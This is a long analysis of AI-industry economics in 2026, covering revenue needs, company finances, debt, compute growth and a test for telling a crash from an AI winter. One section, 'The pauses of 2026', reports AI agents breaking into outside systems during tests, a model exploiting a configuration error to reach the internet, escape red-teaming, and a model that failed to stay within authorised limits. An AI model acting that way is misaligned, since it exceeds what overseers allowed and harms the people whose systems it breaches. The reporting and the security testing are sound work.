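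Nobody knows how long AI chips will stay worth running. In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia points out that Nvidia's next chip promised 2.5 times the performance for 25 per cent more money. A dollar would buy twice as much computing, so anyone renting out older chips would have to roughly halve the price to compete. But this assumes that buyers can get enough new chips. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity, at a much higher price than in its long-term contracts. While computing is this scarce, companies will keep using old chips, but those chips could lose their value quickly once the shortage ends.

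The last step requires care to avoid double counting. Suppose a law firm pays OpenAI $100, OpenAI pays Microsoft $60 for computing, and Microsoft pays Nvidia $30 for chips. The three companies have combined sales of $190, but only $100 came from outside the group. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025 and costs of $34 billion, and it paid close to half of those costs to Microsoft, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors. Those figures come from accounts that the writer Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Microsoft said in April 2026 that its AI business had reached a run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) of $37 billion, according to Financial Express' *Big Tech Earnings Report* (2026). Adding that to OpenAI's revenue would count some of the same money twice.

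### Cahn's calculation

As a shortcut, Cahn multiplies Nvidia's data-centre revenue for one quarter by four to get a year's chip sales. He doubles the result because chips are only about half the cost of a data centre, and the rest goes on things such as energy, buildings and backup generators. Then he doubles it again so that the companies selling AI can keep half their revenue after paying for computing.

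Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026, so the calculation gives 89 × 4 × 2 × 2 = $1,424 billion, or about $1.4 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October, which raises the result to $1.72 trillion. Nvidia expects total revenue of about $130 billion in the current quarter. If data centres again bring in 93 per cent of it, the result is $1.9 trillion. That quarter has an extra week, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026), and correcting for it lowers the result to $1.8 trillion.

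Cahn's answer is the revenue that one year's equipment has to bring in over its whole life, as he explains in his latest update, *AI's $1.5T Question* (2026). People often mistake it for the revenue the industry needs every year. If the equipment lasts five years, a year's purchases at October's rate would need to bring in about $344 billion a year. The industry would need the full $1.72 trillion every year only if companies kept buying at that rate for five years, because they would then have five years' worth of equipment in use.

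The table starts from the October figure and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Revenue needed over the equipment's life | Revenue needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cahn's method, with a five-year life | $1.72 trillion | $344 billion |
| Chips are 60% of the cost | $1.43 trillion | $287 billion |
| Chips are 40% of the cost | $2.15 trillion | $430 billion |
| Sellers keep 30% of revenue | $1.23 trillion | $246 billion |
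| Sellers keep 70% of revenue | $2.87 trillion | $574 billion |
| Equipment lasts seven years | $1.72 trillion | $246 billion |
| Equipment lasts three years | $1.72 trillion | $574 billion |

Cahn also checks his answer by doubling the big cloud companies' capex, which avoids guessing what share of the cost is chips. Doubling the four companies' latest planned capex gives $1.44–1.48 trillion. This method leaves out smaller cloud companies, which buy many of Nvidia's chips. The Nvidia method includes those purchases but leaves out chips from other makers, such as Google's TPUs (its own AI chips), and Cahn expects it to underestimate the rising cost of memory. Both methods are rough, but their results are close enough to show the scale of the problem.

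### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic has filed accounts with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI is still private and has not published any accounts, so the figures for OpenAI are less reliable.

| Figure | Amount | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue, July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion, equal to $68 billion a year | Anthropic, in its filing |
| Anthropic's run rate in July | Over $65 billion | Unnamed sources |
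| Anthropic's expected run rate at the end of 2026 | $100 billion | Unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's revenue, July to September 2026 | About $10 billion, equal to $40 billion a year | Press report |
| OpenAI's run rate at the end of September | Close to $50 billion | OpenAI's finance chief, in an interview |
| OpenAI's run rate at the end of November | $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

Run rates can mislead even when a company supplies them. OpenAI first indicated to investors that its September run rate was approaching $70 billion, then told them it was almost $50 billion. The Irish Times' *OpenAI tells investors revenue run rate is $20bn below earlier indication* (2026) attributes most of the difference to an attempt to match Anthropic's accounting. Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud companies such as Amazon as revenue, and treats the cloud companies' cut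 as a cost. OpenAI normally leaves such sales out.

Anthropic's third-quarter pace and OpenAI's run rate total about $118 billion a year in revenue. That is roughly a third of the $344 billion needed to support a year of purchases at October's rate, and less than half of what is needed even under the most favourable assumptions in the table. The comparison is a little harsh because much of that equipment has yet to earn anything. However, Cahn estimates that everything bought since ChatGPT's release must bring in about $3 trillion over its lifetime. Excluding the $1.5 trillion for 2026, the older equipment would still need to bring in about $300 billion a year over five years. Google, Microsoft and others also earn money from AI, and Meta uses it to sell more advertising, but nobody has published a total that avoids double counting.

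The gap could still close. AI revenue would have to grow by about 71 per cent a year to rise from $118 billion to $1.72 trillion in five years. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently grown much faster than that. OpenAI began 2026 with a run rate of $20 billion, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier. But Anthropic's growth is already slowing. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, then grew by 47 per cent in the third.

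OpenAI's growth may have slowed much more. On 3 December the Wall Street Journal reported that the company's revenue run rate had hardly changed in two months and was nearly 20 per cent below its internal fourth-quarter forecast, which implies a forecast of a little over $60 billion. The article, which also appeared as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), relies on unnamed people, who largely blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2. But OpenAI didn't release that model until 17 November, so it can't explain why sales were already flat in October. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to The Standard's *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports*. If the report is accurate, OpenAI still earns two and a half times as much as in January. Two months of flat sales are a warning sign, but they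 aren't enough to show that customers are leaving.

### What Anthropic's listing documents show

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public, in October 2026. It amended the document on 2 November and raised $81 billion in the share sale later that month. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion in nine months, but $94 billion of that came from a change in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can swap for shares. When Anthropic's shares become more valuable, so do the notes, and accounting rules record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

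The operating result is more useful because it leaves out such changes. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) attributes the loss mainly to the $5 billion of short-term computing and $2 billion of non-cash charges for a donation programme.

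Anthropic appears to make money when customers use its models, though sceptics often suspect that AI companies lose money on every use. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) calculates that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers. That left 85 cents of every dollar, or 66 cents after marketing and payments to partners. But most of Anthropic's computing went on training, research and internal use, and those costs matter too, because customers would probably switch to a rival if Anthropic stopped improving its models.

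A better test therefore compares Anthropic's revenue with the cost of all its computing. The company had 40 cents of revenue per dollar of computing in early 2025 and $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026. The amended filing implies about $1.72 for the third quarter. Cahn's second doubling requires $2 of revenue for each dollar of computing, so by his standard Anthropic's revenue is close to supporting its present capacity.

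The computing capacity Anthropic has ordered is much harder to pay for. The company has signed contracts worth about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. About $70 billion of this falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter pace. About $378 billion more falls due between then and the end of 2030, or about $116 billion a year. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi considers the company profitable and points out that in June it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, but both points describe the period before most of these payments begin. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said early in 2026 that the company could go bankrupt if it bought computing for tenfold yearly growth and grew only fivefold.

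OpenAI has less room for error. It has lower revenue and much larger losses, and it has committed to around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. It says it ended September with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet.

### Debt and circular deals

The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres mostly out of their own profits, but they are now borrowing much more. Tunguz estimates that the big cloud companies sold an average of $20 billion of bonds a year from 2020 to 2024 and $96 billion in 2025, and expects them to sell $159 billion in 2026. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, was only $1.2 billion in the year to spring 2026. Borrowing makes a shortfall in demand more dangerous, because a company owes interest and repayments even if its data centres earn nothing.

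Some of the borrowing that benefits AI companies doesn't appear as their own debt. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) describes deals in which a specially created company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. The chipmaker Broadcom promises to cover the debt if necessary. One such deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion.

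Banks were also preparing a $60 billion package to finance chips for Anthropic and others, with $42 billion of senior debt and $18 billion of junior debt. Junior lenders get their money back only after senior lenders do. If the lenders recovered only $45 billion from the chips and rents, and nobody else covered the difference, senior lenders would get their full $42 billion and junior lenders would get $3 billion.

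In a circular deal, a supplier invests in its own customer. *OpenAI, The ‘Bailout,’ and The Likely Path Forward* (Kantrowitz, 2025) mentions a $100 billion deal between OpenAI and Nvidia and another that could give OpenAI 10 per cent of rival chipmaker AMD. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales and, at Nvidia's gross margin of about 75 per cent, $7.5 billion of gross profit. But no outside customer has paid anything, and the chipmaker has swapped its cash for shares in the AI company.

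Such a deal can be legitimate. Carmakers also lend people money to buy cars, and a supplier may have good reason to think its customer will succeed. But if the customer fails, the supplier loses both its investment and a source of sales.

Investment that returns to the investor as revenue can explain only part of the boom. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic and may add up to $15 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon. Google has invested about $23 billion and may add $20 billion, and Anthropic has promised to spend at least $114.5 billion with Google. Even if Anthropic received all of the possible investment and spent the full total on the two investors' services, it would have to find about two thirds of the promised money elsewhere.

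The contracts determine who loses first if demand falls short.

| Who | What they have promised or financed | What happens if demand falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's shareholders | Minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft totalling about $269 billion | Anthropic has to pay even for capacity it doesn't use |
| SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company | Chips that Anthropic may rent for up to $120.5 billion | Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so SpaceXAI may have to find another tenant |
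| Broadcom | Support for most or all of the debt behind Anthropic's rented chips | Broadcom has to cover the shortfall |
| Nvidia | $390 billion of orders to its suppliers and $110 billion of investments in other companies | Nvidia may have to pay for parts it can't sell, and its investments may lose value |

If Anthropic itself failed, the minimum payments would stop too, leaving Google and Amazon with spare data centres and worthless shares. So a company can pass on the risk of weak demand only to someone who can absorb the losses. Taxpayers have not agreed to take on that risk. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, raised the idea of federal loan guarantees in November 2025 but then retracted it, and the White House ruled out a bailout.

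### Whether customers get their money back

AI companies can keep raising their revenue only if customers find the products worth paying for. *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a report from a project at MIT, claimed that 95 per cent of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. Newspapers repeated the number widely, but the method was weak. The report drew on interviews with people at 52 organisations, 153 survey responses from managers at conferences and a review of about 300 publicly announced projects. None of these was a random sample, and the report relied heavily on what people told the researchers rather than on company accounts.

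The 95 per cent also included organisations that had never run a pilot. The report found that 60 per cent of organisations had considered AI tools built for a particular task, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had put one into successful use, so a quarter of those that ran a pilot succeeded. By comparison, about 40 per cent of organisations had put general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT into use. The report predates the latest agents, so it is weak evidence of whether companies in late 2026 are getting a return.

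More recent results from the consulting firm McKinsey are still mixed. *The state of AI in 2026* finds that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion are expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of respondents who report any effect on profits before interest and tax has hardly changed and remains below 40 per cent. These are managers' own estimates, and McKinsey sells advice on adopting AI, so it has little reason to make the returns look poor.

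The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms telling the Census Bureau they used AI had risen from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. This figure doesn't measure how much firms spend on AI or gain from it, because a firm where one person drafts emails with ChatGPT counts the same as a bank with thousands of paid accounts.

Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) reports that Anthropic had a net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, meaning that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. Companies that bought expert systems in the 1980s often gave up on them, but Anthropic's figures show no similar pattern. However, customers can spend more on its models without earning more from them, and the five largest supply about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue. If some of those customers resell the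 models in products that lose money, their demand also depends on investors.

Profits may also fail to rise because competition passes the benefit on to customers. If every accounting firm uses AI to do an audit in half the time, clients will expect to pay less. The firms may be no more profitable, but no firm could stop paying for AI because its competitors would undercut it.

### Paying slowly, without AGI

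In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Their view is consistent with adoption running ahead of profits. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, getting people to try those products, and reorganising work around them. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up only the first. The rest depend on how fast people and institutions can change, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and regulators are cautious.

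Their main historical example is the electrification of factories. Owners who only replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, when they redesigned their buildings, production lines and working practices around small motors that they could put wherever they needed power. On this view, AI can likewise be very profitable without becoming AGI.

Much of Anthropic's twelvefold growth in a year comes from programming, where tests catch many of AI's mistakes and few regulators restrict its use. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI is a normal technology implies quick adoption under those conditions, so the growth can fit their view even though it seems too fast for a normal technology. The slower progress in company profits also fits. Their view would be hard to defend if agents soon spread as quickly through hospitals, courts and banks.

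Slow adoption could be good for the economy and still ruin the people financing the present boom. If AI revenue took ten years, rather than five, to grow from $118 billion to $1.72 trillion, it would be about $450 billion in the fifth year. That is roughly a quarter of what the data centres would need if companies had kept buying at October's rate. A power station could still be useful if factories took years to modernise, but most of the chips bought in 2026 would be close to worn out or obsolete by that fifth year. In Sequoia's *AI in 2026* (2025), Cahn expects companies to keep adopting AI even if AGI doesn't arrive until the 2030s, but warns that the equipment being bought now may be out of date by then. The companies buying it would have to cut their spending well before the money ran out, which those with long contracts can't easily do.

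## What would happen to progress if spending stopped growing

If AI companies stopped raising their spending, their models would still improve, because money for chips explains only part of recent progress. Developers have trained models with more computing power, but they have also found better algorithms, prepared better data and let models do more computing each time someone uses them. The size of the slowdown would depend on how much each of these contributes, and on whether the last three could continue without more chips.

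### How fast each part is growing

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used to train notable models has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year. The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly, with the computing power of those sold each quarter increasing by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

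The leading companies have grown faster than the market by taking a larger share of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. This can't last, because a company that started with a tenth of the world's AI computing power and quadrupled its own every year, while the total grew 2.5 times a year, would need all of it within five years.

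Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with less computing power. If training a given model takes a third of the computing power it took last year, the same chips can do the work of three times as many. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as physical computing power multiplied by this gain in efficiency.

The size of the yearly gain from software is very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured how much models within the same family improved with larger training runs, and attributed the rest of the industry's progress to software. Its central estimate was a sixfold gain each year, with a range from no gain to a 50-fold gain.

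Researchers also disagree about what to count. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* holds the data and model size fixed and finds a gain of only about 1.6 times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3 times from the falling cost of running open models. At the other extreme, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* measures how much less compute later developers need to match an ability others have already reached. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses 10 times a year and gives an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

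Ho suspects that most of the gain comes from data. Developers now filter their training text heavily and use existing models to write more of it, called synthetic data. They can also train a small model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training computation. Distillation helps followers more than leaders, because somebody has to train the larger model first.

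### A worked example

If computing power grows 5-fold a year and algorithms improve 3-fold, effective compute grows 5 × 3 = 15-fold a year. If spending stopped growing, computing power would still increase, because each generation of chips does more per dollar. The forum post *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* puts that improvement at 1.4-fold a year. If we round that up to 1.5, effective compute would grow 1.5 × 3 = 4.5-fold a year.

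If effective compute grew by a factor of 4.5 instead of 15 over the same period, progress would slow to about 56% of its previous pace. Models tend to improve by a similar amount each time effective compute grows by the same multiple, so the pace of progress is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor, and ln 4.5 ÷ ln 15 = 0.56. An improvement that used to take 12 months would take about 22.

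Ho and colleagues get a similar answer from benchmark scores. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year on their scale, and they estimate that about 0.3 of this would have happened even if training computation had not grown. But their range is 0.1 to 0.5, so progress without that growth could be anywhere from a fifth to nine tenths as fast.

The slowdown would also be gradual, because companies would keep using the chips they already own. If purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year and budgets then stayed flat, the world's total would still grow about 1.8-fold in the first year and 1.6-fold in the second. Even if companies halved their budgets, the total would grow about 1.4-fold a year. These figures assume the 1.4-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar and that no chips wear out.

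However, research might get a smaller share of that total, because a company that could no longer raise money might have to move chips from training and research to serving customers.

### Whether algorithms would slow down too

The main objection to the example is that algorithms might not keep improving threefold each year without more computing power. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and an idea that works in a small model often fails in a large one.

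*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents a model in which computing power for experiments is the only input to algorithmic research. In this model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of METR's time horizon. If computing power grew by a factor of 1.5 a year instead of 5, its growth rate would fall to a quarter on a logarithmic scale, and algorithms would improve by a factor of only about 1.3 a year.

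| Scenario | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective compute | Pace compared with before | Time for the horizon to double |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending keeps rising | 5 times | 3 times | 15 times | 100% | 4 months |
| Spending stops rising, algorithms unaffected | 1.5 times | 3 times | 4.5 times | 56% | 7 months |
| Spending stops rising, algorithms slow in proportion | 1.5 times | 1.3 times | 2 times | 25% | 16 months |

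If we extrapolate from the same 40 hours as before, the horizon in November 2028 would be about 15 working months in the top row, 10 weeks in the middle row and just under 3 weeks in the bottom row.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028. AI systems would then reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. Those dates already look too late, since at the recent pace the horizon would pass a month during 2027. The model's proportional rule also looks too strict, because METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up without faster growth in training computation, though Anthropic may have had more computing power for experiments.

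Gundlach and colleagues give another reason to expect algorithmic progress to slow. They found that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over older long short-term memory networks in larger training runs. Epoch AI reads their results as a 6.3-fold saving in computation at 10^15 calculations and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10^16. Some apparent algorithmic progress may therefore come from using a few old inventions in ever larger training runs, and that part would end if training runs stopped growing.

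Their experiments were tiny, though. The largest model had 29 million adjustable numbers, and the researchers had to extrapolate by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the training runs of 2023. Ho also points out that models improved in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data. If spending stayed flat, progress would probably fall somewhere between the two slower rows of the table.

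### Chips, electricity and text

Physical shortages could limit computing power even if investors kept providing money. Epoch AI finds that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, although supply is growing quickly. The computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

Running agents takes a lot of fast memory as well as processing speed. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents on leading models at once. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a compute shortage soon, which would raise the price of the best models and push everyday users towards smaller ones.

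A fall in spending would ease such a shortage. At Nvidia's gross margin, a chip that sells for $100 costs about $25 to make. If demand weakened, Nvidia could halve its prices and still earn a gross profit, and laboratories that still had cash could buy twice as many chips for the same money. Lower prices would soften the effect of a crash on research.

Electricity is harder to increase quickly, because the power plants and grid connections a large site needs can take years to build. The largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, had a capacity of about 946 megawatts in September, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a collection of Epoch AI's posts, includes a forecast that no site will be much larger until the second half of 2027, after which growth should return to its earlier trend. Until then, companies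 can spread their work over several sites.

Local opposition may delay some of those sites. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in November American voters passed over 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres.

Training text once looked like the most serious limit. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI warned that developers might run out of high-quality text before 2026. In a 2024 revision, they estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text and that developers would use them up between 2026 and 2032. Under the scaling law described earlier, the part of a model's error due to limited data would then stop falling, however large the model.

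Synthetic data and reinforcement learning have made this limit less important. A model that practises on checkable problems produces its own training material, and a program can discard the wrong answers. But the method works best for mathematics and programming, and somebody still has to create the problems. Epoch AI says OpenAI and Anthropic are spending billions of dollars on data, so a company short of money would have to cut its data spending too.

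### Toby Ord's argument for a slowdown

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord expects progress to slow even if spending keeps rising. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from early 2026, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

Ord's argument starts from how cheap reinforcement learning used to be. Suppose a training run costs $100 million, including $1 million for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total to only $109 million, and a second raises it to $199 million. A third raises it to $1.1 billion. Ord estimated in October 2025 that companies had already expanded reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs, which they can't do again.

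He also thinks reinforcement learning gives poor returns. In OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, using 100 times more computing to answer questions raised the score on a mathematics test from about 20 to 80 per cent. The same increase in computing for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. At that rate, reinforcement learning would need 10,000 times more computing to match the larger gain. Much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning, which the developer has to pay for every time someone uses the model, whereas the cost of training can be spread across millions of users.

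Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but replies that the cost of any given ability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. Scoring about 27 per cent on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. If a job costs $50,000 when an AI can first do it, a tenfold yearly fall would bring the cost to $500 within two years. Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000, because Ord took it from a few points on charts with no numbers on their horizontal axes and because better training methods can improve the returns.

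Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* adds that models use more computing power partly because they now do bigger jobs. A person's work also costs more when it takes a week instead of an hour. The extra computing power is a problem only if it costs more than the work is worth.

Epoch AI's reply is convincing about abilities that models already have, since those will get cheaper. It is less convincing about the newest abilities, which nobody has yet had time to make cheaper. METR's results for 2026 show little sign of a slowdown, but Ord was mostly predicting one from 2027. If he is right, flat spending would slow progress more than the worked example suggests, because companies would lose the extra money just as each improvement became more expensive.

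### The pauses of 2026

Companies can also slow down on purpose while they still have plenty of money. During a security evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, said that month that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

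OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to escape from its systems and fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October.

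Some industry leaders want a longer or more general slowdown. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei called for outside evaluators within AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself. But that month they and other technology leaders signed an accord with President Trump that relies mostly on voluntary measures, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

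Congress may go further after the midterm elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Proposals in Congress include compulsory safety audits and a ban on superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). However, National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* points out that most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and that Trump can veto them. It predicts that hearings and investigations will come first.

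A tax change could slow construction without restricting AI directly. Leading Democrats want to roll back bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting $100 of chips immediately saves $21 in the first year. Spreading the deduction evenly over six years saves the same total but only $3.50 in the first year, so a company would need more cash up front.

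### How a pause could become a winter

OpenAI kept its staff, customers and investors during its 11-day pause and went back to work once it had fixed the problem, so the pause was not a small winter. Even a year-long ban on larger training runs wouldn't by itself be a winter if funding continued and researchers could work on smaller models, safety or new applications. Researchers might also catch up quickly afterwards, using the chips and ideas accumulated during the ban.

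A pause is dangerous for a company because it still has to pay its bills. Anthropic's commitments for the coming year already slightly exceed a year of revenue at its third-quarter pace, and they rise steeply after that. If a pause stopped its revenue from growing, sales wouldn't cover those payments, let alone salaries, and Anthropic would have to draw on the money it has raised.

OpenAI may already have experienced a mild version of this. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests. Two months of flat revenue followed, as described earlier. The timing doesn't prove that the delay caused the flat revenue, but the delay fits the timing better than GPT-6.2 does as an explanation.

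If one company pauses alone, its customers can move to a rival, and the industry loses little. A pause across the industry protects each company from its rivals but threatens all their suppliers and lenders at once. Chipmakers would lose orders, lenders would ask for higher interest, and some companies might not be able to refinance their debts. The pause would become an AI winter if investors stayed away for years after it ended. An open-ended pause is much riskier than one with a fixed end date, because lenders can't tell how long a borrower will have to survive without new products.

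## Telling a market crash from an AI winter

Even if AI companies have promised more than they can pay for, only their shareholders and lenders might lose money. A fall in share prices leads to an AI winter only if money becomes harder to raise, companies cut their investment, the cuts extend to research, and researchers give up on the field. The later steps take years, so a fall in share prices can be an early warning, but many falls don't lead to those steps.

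### A test in five stages

| Stage | What to measure | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prices fall | The value of a broad group of AI shares | 40 per cent below its peak |
| 2. Finance tightens | Money AI companies raise from new shares, bonds and loans | Half as much as a year earlier, for two quarters in a row |
| 3. Companies cut investment | Yearly capex of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta | Half its peak |
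| 4. Research shrinks | AI research jobs in companies, and public grants for AI after inflation | A third below the peak for two years |
| 5. People leave | Researchers publishing at the main AI conferences, and new doctoral students | A third below the peak for three years |

The first threshold follows *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2018), which defines a crash as a fall of at least 40 per cent. The third roughly matches what happened to American telecom investment after 2000. The others are round numbers, large enough that ordinary ups and downs are unlikely to reach them. Other thresholds would also work, as long as people set them before seeing the results.

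A downturn is an AI winter only if all five stages occur. If the four companies halved their planned capital spending this year, they would spend only slightly less than in 2025, and investment can recover within a few years. A field that loses its students recovers more slowly, because training a new researcher takes five years or more.

The stages can come in a different order. In the 1970s, governments cut funding for AI research without a crash in AI shares coming first, since hardly any such shares existed.

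### How often booms end in crashes

The economist Eugene Fama doubts that anyone can identify a bubble before it bursts, and *Bubbles for Fama* tests his claim. Greenwood and colleagues looked for every American industry since 1928 whose shares had risen very quickly. To count as a run-up, an industry had to return at least 100 per cent over two years and beat the whole market by at least 100 percentage points. If the market gained 30 per cent, for example, the industry had to gain at least 130 per cent. It also had to return at least 50 per cent over five years, which excludes most recoveries from an earlier slump.

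They then checked whether the industry's shares fell by at least 40 per cent from any point in the next two years. They repeated this with lower and higher run-up thresholds.

| Minimum rise over two years | Run-ups found | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 168 | 20% |
| 75% | 77 | 36% |
| 100% | 40 | 53% |
| 125% | 21 | 76% |
| 150% | 15 | 80% |

Of the 40 American industries whose shares had a run-up of 100 per cent, 21 crashed, whereas an industry picked at random had a 14 per cent chance of crashing in any two-year period. A very steep rise is therefore a warning. But Fama was right about average returns, because shares neither gained nor lost on average in the two years after the run-up. The 21 industries that crashed lost 42 per cent on average, while the other 19 gained 46 per cent. Prices in the industries that crashed rose another 30 per cent on average before they peaked,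 so anyone who bet against them immediately could have lost a lot of money first.

The 21 crashes fall into about eight periods, with four in 1928–29 and five in 1999–2000. If all 40 run-ups were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash rate would be about 37 to 68 per cent. Many of them belong to the same booms, so the real uncertainty is greater. Greenwood and colleagues found a similar crash rate of 50 per cent in 107 run-ups outside the United States, but many of those also came from the same few booms.

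Fast sales growth is limited reassurance against a crash, because in the American data it did not help to distinguish the run-ups that crashed from those that didn't. Crashes were more likely when volatility had increased, more companies had issued new shares, newer companies' share prices had risen faster than older ones', or the price rise had accelerated. At least one of these signs, the issuing of new shares, has been conspicuous in AI this year.

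None of this predicts a winter, though. The industries that crashed include cars and electrical equipment in the late 1920s and computer software in 1999, and all three later grew much larger.

### The dot-com crash

The Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, peaked in March 2000 and had lost 78 per cent of its value by October 2002. Software shares met the definition of a run-up in March 1999, rose another 59 per cent over the next 11 months and then fell by 60 per cent. Many of the internet companies that went bankrupt had high valuations but little profit, according to EconoFact. Amazon survived, although its shares fell by more than 90 per cent.

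Telecom companies had borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable for internet traffic, but traffic grew more slowly than they expected. Global Crossing filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July, in what was then the largest bankruptcy in American history. American telecom companies roughly halved their capital spending between 2000 and 2003, and venture capital investment fell by about 80 per cent.

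Yet the number of internet users worldwide rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. EconoFact points out that Google and Facebook later found ways to make large profits from advertising.

The dot-com crash reached the first three stages of the test without causing an internet winter. The last two stages are less clear. Corporate laboratories such as Bell Labs shrank, but the US National Science Foundation increased its spending on computing research. The number of students starting computer science degrees at American research universities halved between 2000 and 2006, so in this respect the crash was more like a winter than people usually remember.

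This precedent is less comforting for AI because a financial crash would affect company-funded research sooner. Fibre laid in 2000 was also still useful ten years later, after others had bought it cheaply, whereas AI chips lose their value much faster.

### Autumn 2026 in order

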